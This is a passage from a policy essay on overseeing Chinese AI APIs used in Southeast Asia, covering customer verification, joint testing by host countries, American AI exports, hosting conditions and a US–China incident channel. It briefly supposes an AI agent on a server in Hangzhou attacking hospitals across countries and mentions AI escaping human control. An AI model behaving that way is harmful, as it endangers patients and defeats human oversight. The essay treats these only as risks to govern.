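BIS now expects data centres to know who owns their customers, but no American rule requires the same of a Chinese company selling an API. A government could require API sellers to verify a customer's identity, ask what the customer is building, and look more closely at large accounts or suspicious requests. A small shop might only have to prove that it exists, while a customer that wanted help finding software flaws would have to show that it was allowed to test the systems involved.

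OpenAI and Anthropic already run similar checks for their models that are best at hacking. BIS and the lawyers who advise data centres are the clearest advocates of such checks for computing power. The law firm Katten recommends that contracts forbid resale to prohibited customers and give the seller the right to audit, suspend or end the service. These terms would transfer easily to APIs, and the right to audit would help with routers, whose many customers share one API key.

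These checks are aimed at a real problem. Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The best objection to the checks is that attackers can avoid them by downloading the model and running a copy that nobody supervises, while honest customers would still have to fill in forms. If the hackers CrowdStrike described had done this, checks wouldn't have helped.

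The objection is strong for models with published weights but much weaker for closed ones. Checks make most sense for the latest Qwen, which nobody can download, and for services that give customers more than the bare model. Malaysia could impose them more easily on Alibaba than on DeepSeek, because Alibaba has more local business to lose. Malaysia should probably exempt small accounts, since a programmer testing an idea poses little danger and may have no company documents to show.

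### Shared testing by host countries

Host countries could split the work of testing the APIs that their businesses use. Singapore could run the tests while Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam supplied questions in their own languages and people to judge the answers. Each government would get the full results and decide for itself what to do with them. Singapore is the natural leader because it brought together testers from nine Asian countries in 2024.

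Using the APIs for these tests would cost little. If the group asked 500 questions in each of four languages, five times each, on six companies' APIs, it would send 60,000 requests. At 500 input and 1,000 output tokens per request, the total would be only $660, even at prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The group could repeat the tests every month, although it would have to pay people to write good questions and check the answers. Automatic grading would reduce that work but would also need checking, particularly in languages that the grading model handles badly.

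Politics is a more serious obstacle than money. Lee argues that Southeast Asian governments try to get as much as they can from both the United States and China without making commitments they can't reverse. If the group jointly reported that a Chinese model was unsafe, it could appear to be taking America's side, especially if it had not tested American models in the same way. Governments might therefore publish only vague results or let the country with the closest ties to Beijing delay publication.

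The group could reduce this problem by testing the most popular models from every country and publishing the scores without recommendations. A hospital in Manila could use a table showing how often each API gave dangerous medical advice in Tagalog. The tests still wouldn't give anyone the power to stop a service, but they would give a ministry evidence it currently lacks for refusing to buy one.

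### American exports as an alternative

The US government wants these customers to buy American AI instead. In July 2025, an executive order created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government can provide financing and diplomatic support for the packages it selects.

Lee supports the aim but thinks Washington relies too much on having the best technology. He wants American companies to build local partnerships and adapt their products to each country's needs. By his count, American investors made more AI deals in Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2021, but Chinese investors put in more money. He regards neither figure as decisive. He thinks the main contest is in six countries: Thailand, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia and Brunei.

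The best objection is that the United States is promoting American AI while showing customers how easily it can cut off their access. After the June order to Anthropic and the November chip licences, a Malaysian minister could reasonably ask what would happen to an American AI package after a disagreement with the White House.

Open American models would address that concern better, because a customer could keep its copy whatever Washington decided. Shivam reports that Nvidia set up the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 to develop open models with companies including France's Mistral AI and India's Sarvam. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do this, since people who run open models need chips, but local developers will still benefit if the coalition produces large models that are good in Malay or Arabic.

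Promoting American AI exports wouldn't by itself give the host country more oversight. If a shop in Jakarta replaced Qwen with Claude, Indonesia would still depend on a foreign company for tests and records. A government could ask for tests and records as part of an export package, and it would have more bargaining power before signing than afterwards.

### Limits on American clouds

Some American politicians want to go further and make it harder for American companies to host Chinese models. The Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot, which would have this effect, and the chairmen of two House committees want to restrict Chinese models more generally. Advocates argue that American clouds shouldn't earn money for Chinese developers or give their models a respectable brand name.

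China may itself block some of what an American ban would cover. Colville thinks the new Chinese requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between developers and global cloud companies. A developer would need an ordinary licence from MOFCOM to give an American cloud company unpublished weights. If MOFCOM refused, an American ban would add nothing. The ban would mainly affect open models.

That makes a complete ban a poor choice for the US government, because customers could move to hosts whose records it can't demand. Moonshot would still lose some revenue, which may be enough to justify a ban for those who mainly want to weaken Chinese developers.

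Conditions on hosting would probably achieve more. The government could require American clouds to test Chinese models, filter dangerous requests, keep logs for a limited time and send no customer prompts to the developer. A customer in Dubai would then have a safer way to use Kimi than downloading it. The conditions would have to be light enough that customers didn't move to a host with none. The government would also find it hard to justify imposing them on Chinese open models but not on equally capable American ones.

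### The US–China dialogue

After President Trump's summit with President Xi in September 2026, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent on a server in Hangzhou began attacking hospitals in several countries. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts, who could order the developer to stop it within hours. Chinese officials could use the channel in the same way if the agent ran on an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

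Both governments say they want to deal with this kind of danger. MOFCOM says China supports dialogue on the spread of AI technology and on AI escaping human control. In early November, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson. If China adopted tests for dangerous abilities and shared the results, foreign customers would benefit even though the rules weren't written for them.

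Relations have already worsened. China's Foreign Ministry said the US rule on rented chips violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The spokesman may have meant the trade truce, the September agreements or both. Either government could abandon a channel over a chip dispute, so it is not a reliable safety system. Each government also has reasons to conceal an accident involving one of its best models, and if an attacker uses a downloaded copy, there may be no developer to contact.

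Malaysia and Indonesia are not part of this dialogue. If a Chinese model harmed customers in Kuala Lumpur, Beijing might tell Washington before it told Malaysia, or tell neither. China and the United States could agree to notify any country whose people or computers were affected. That would be a small commitment for them, and Malaysia could start by asking each of them separately to make it.
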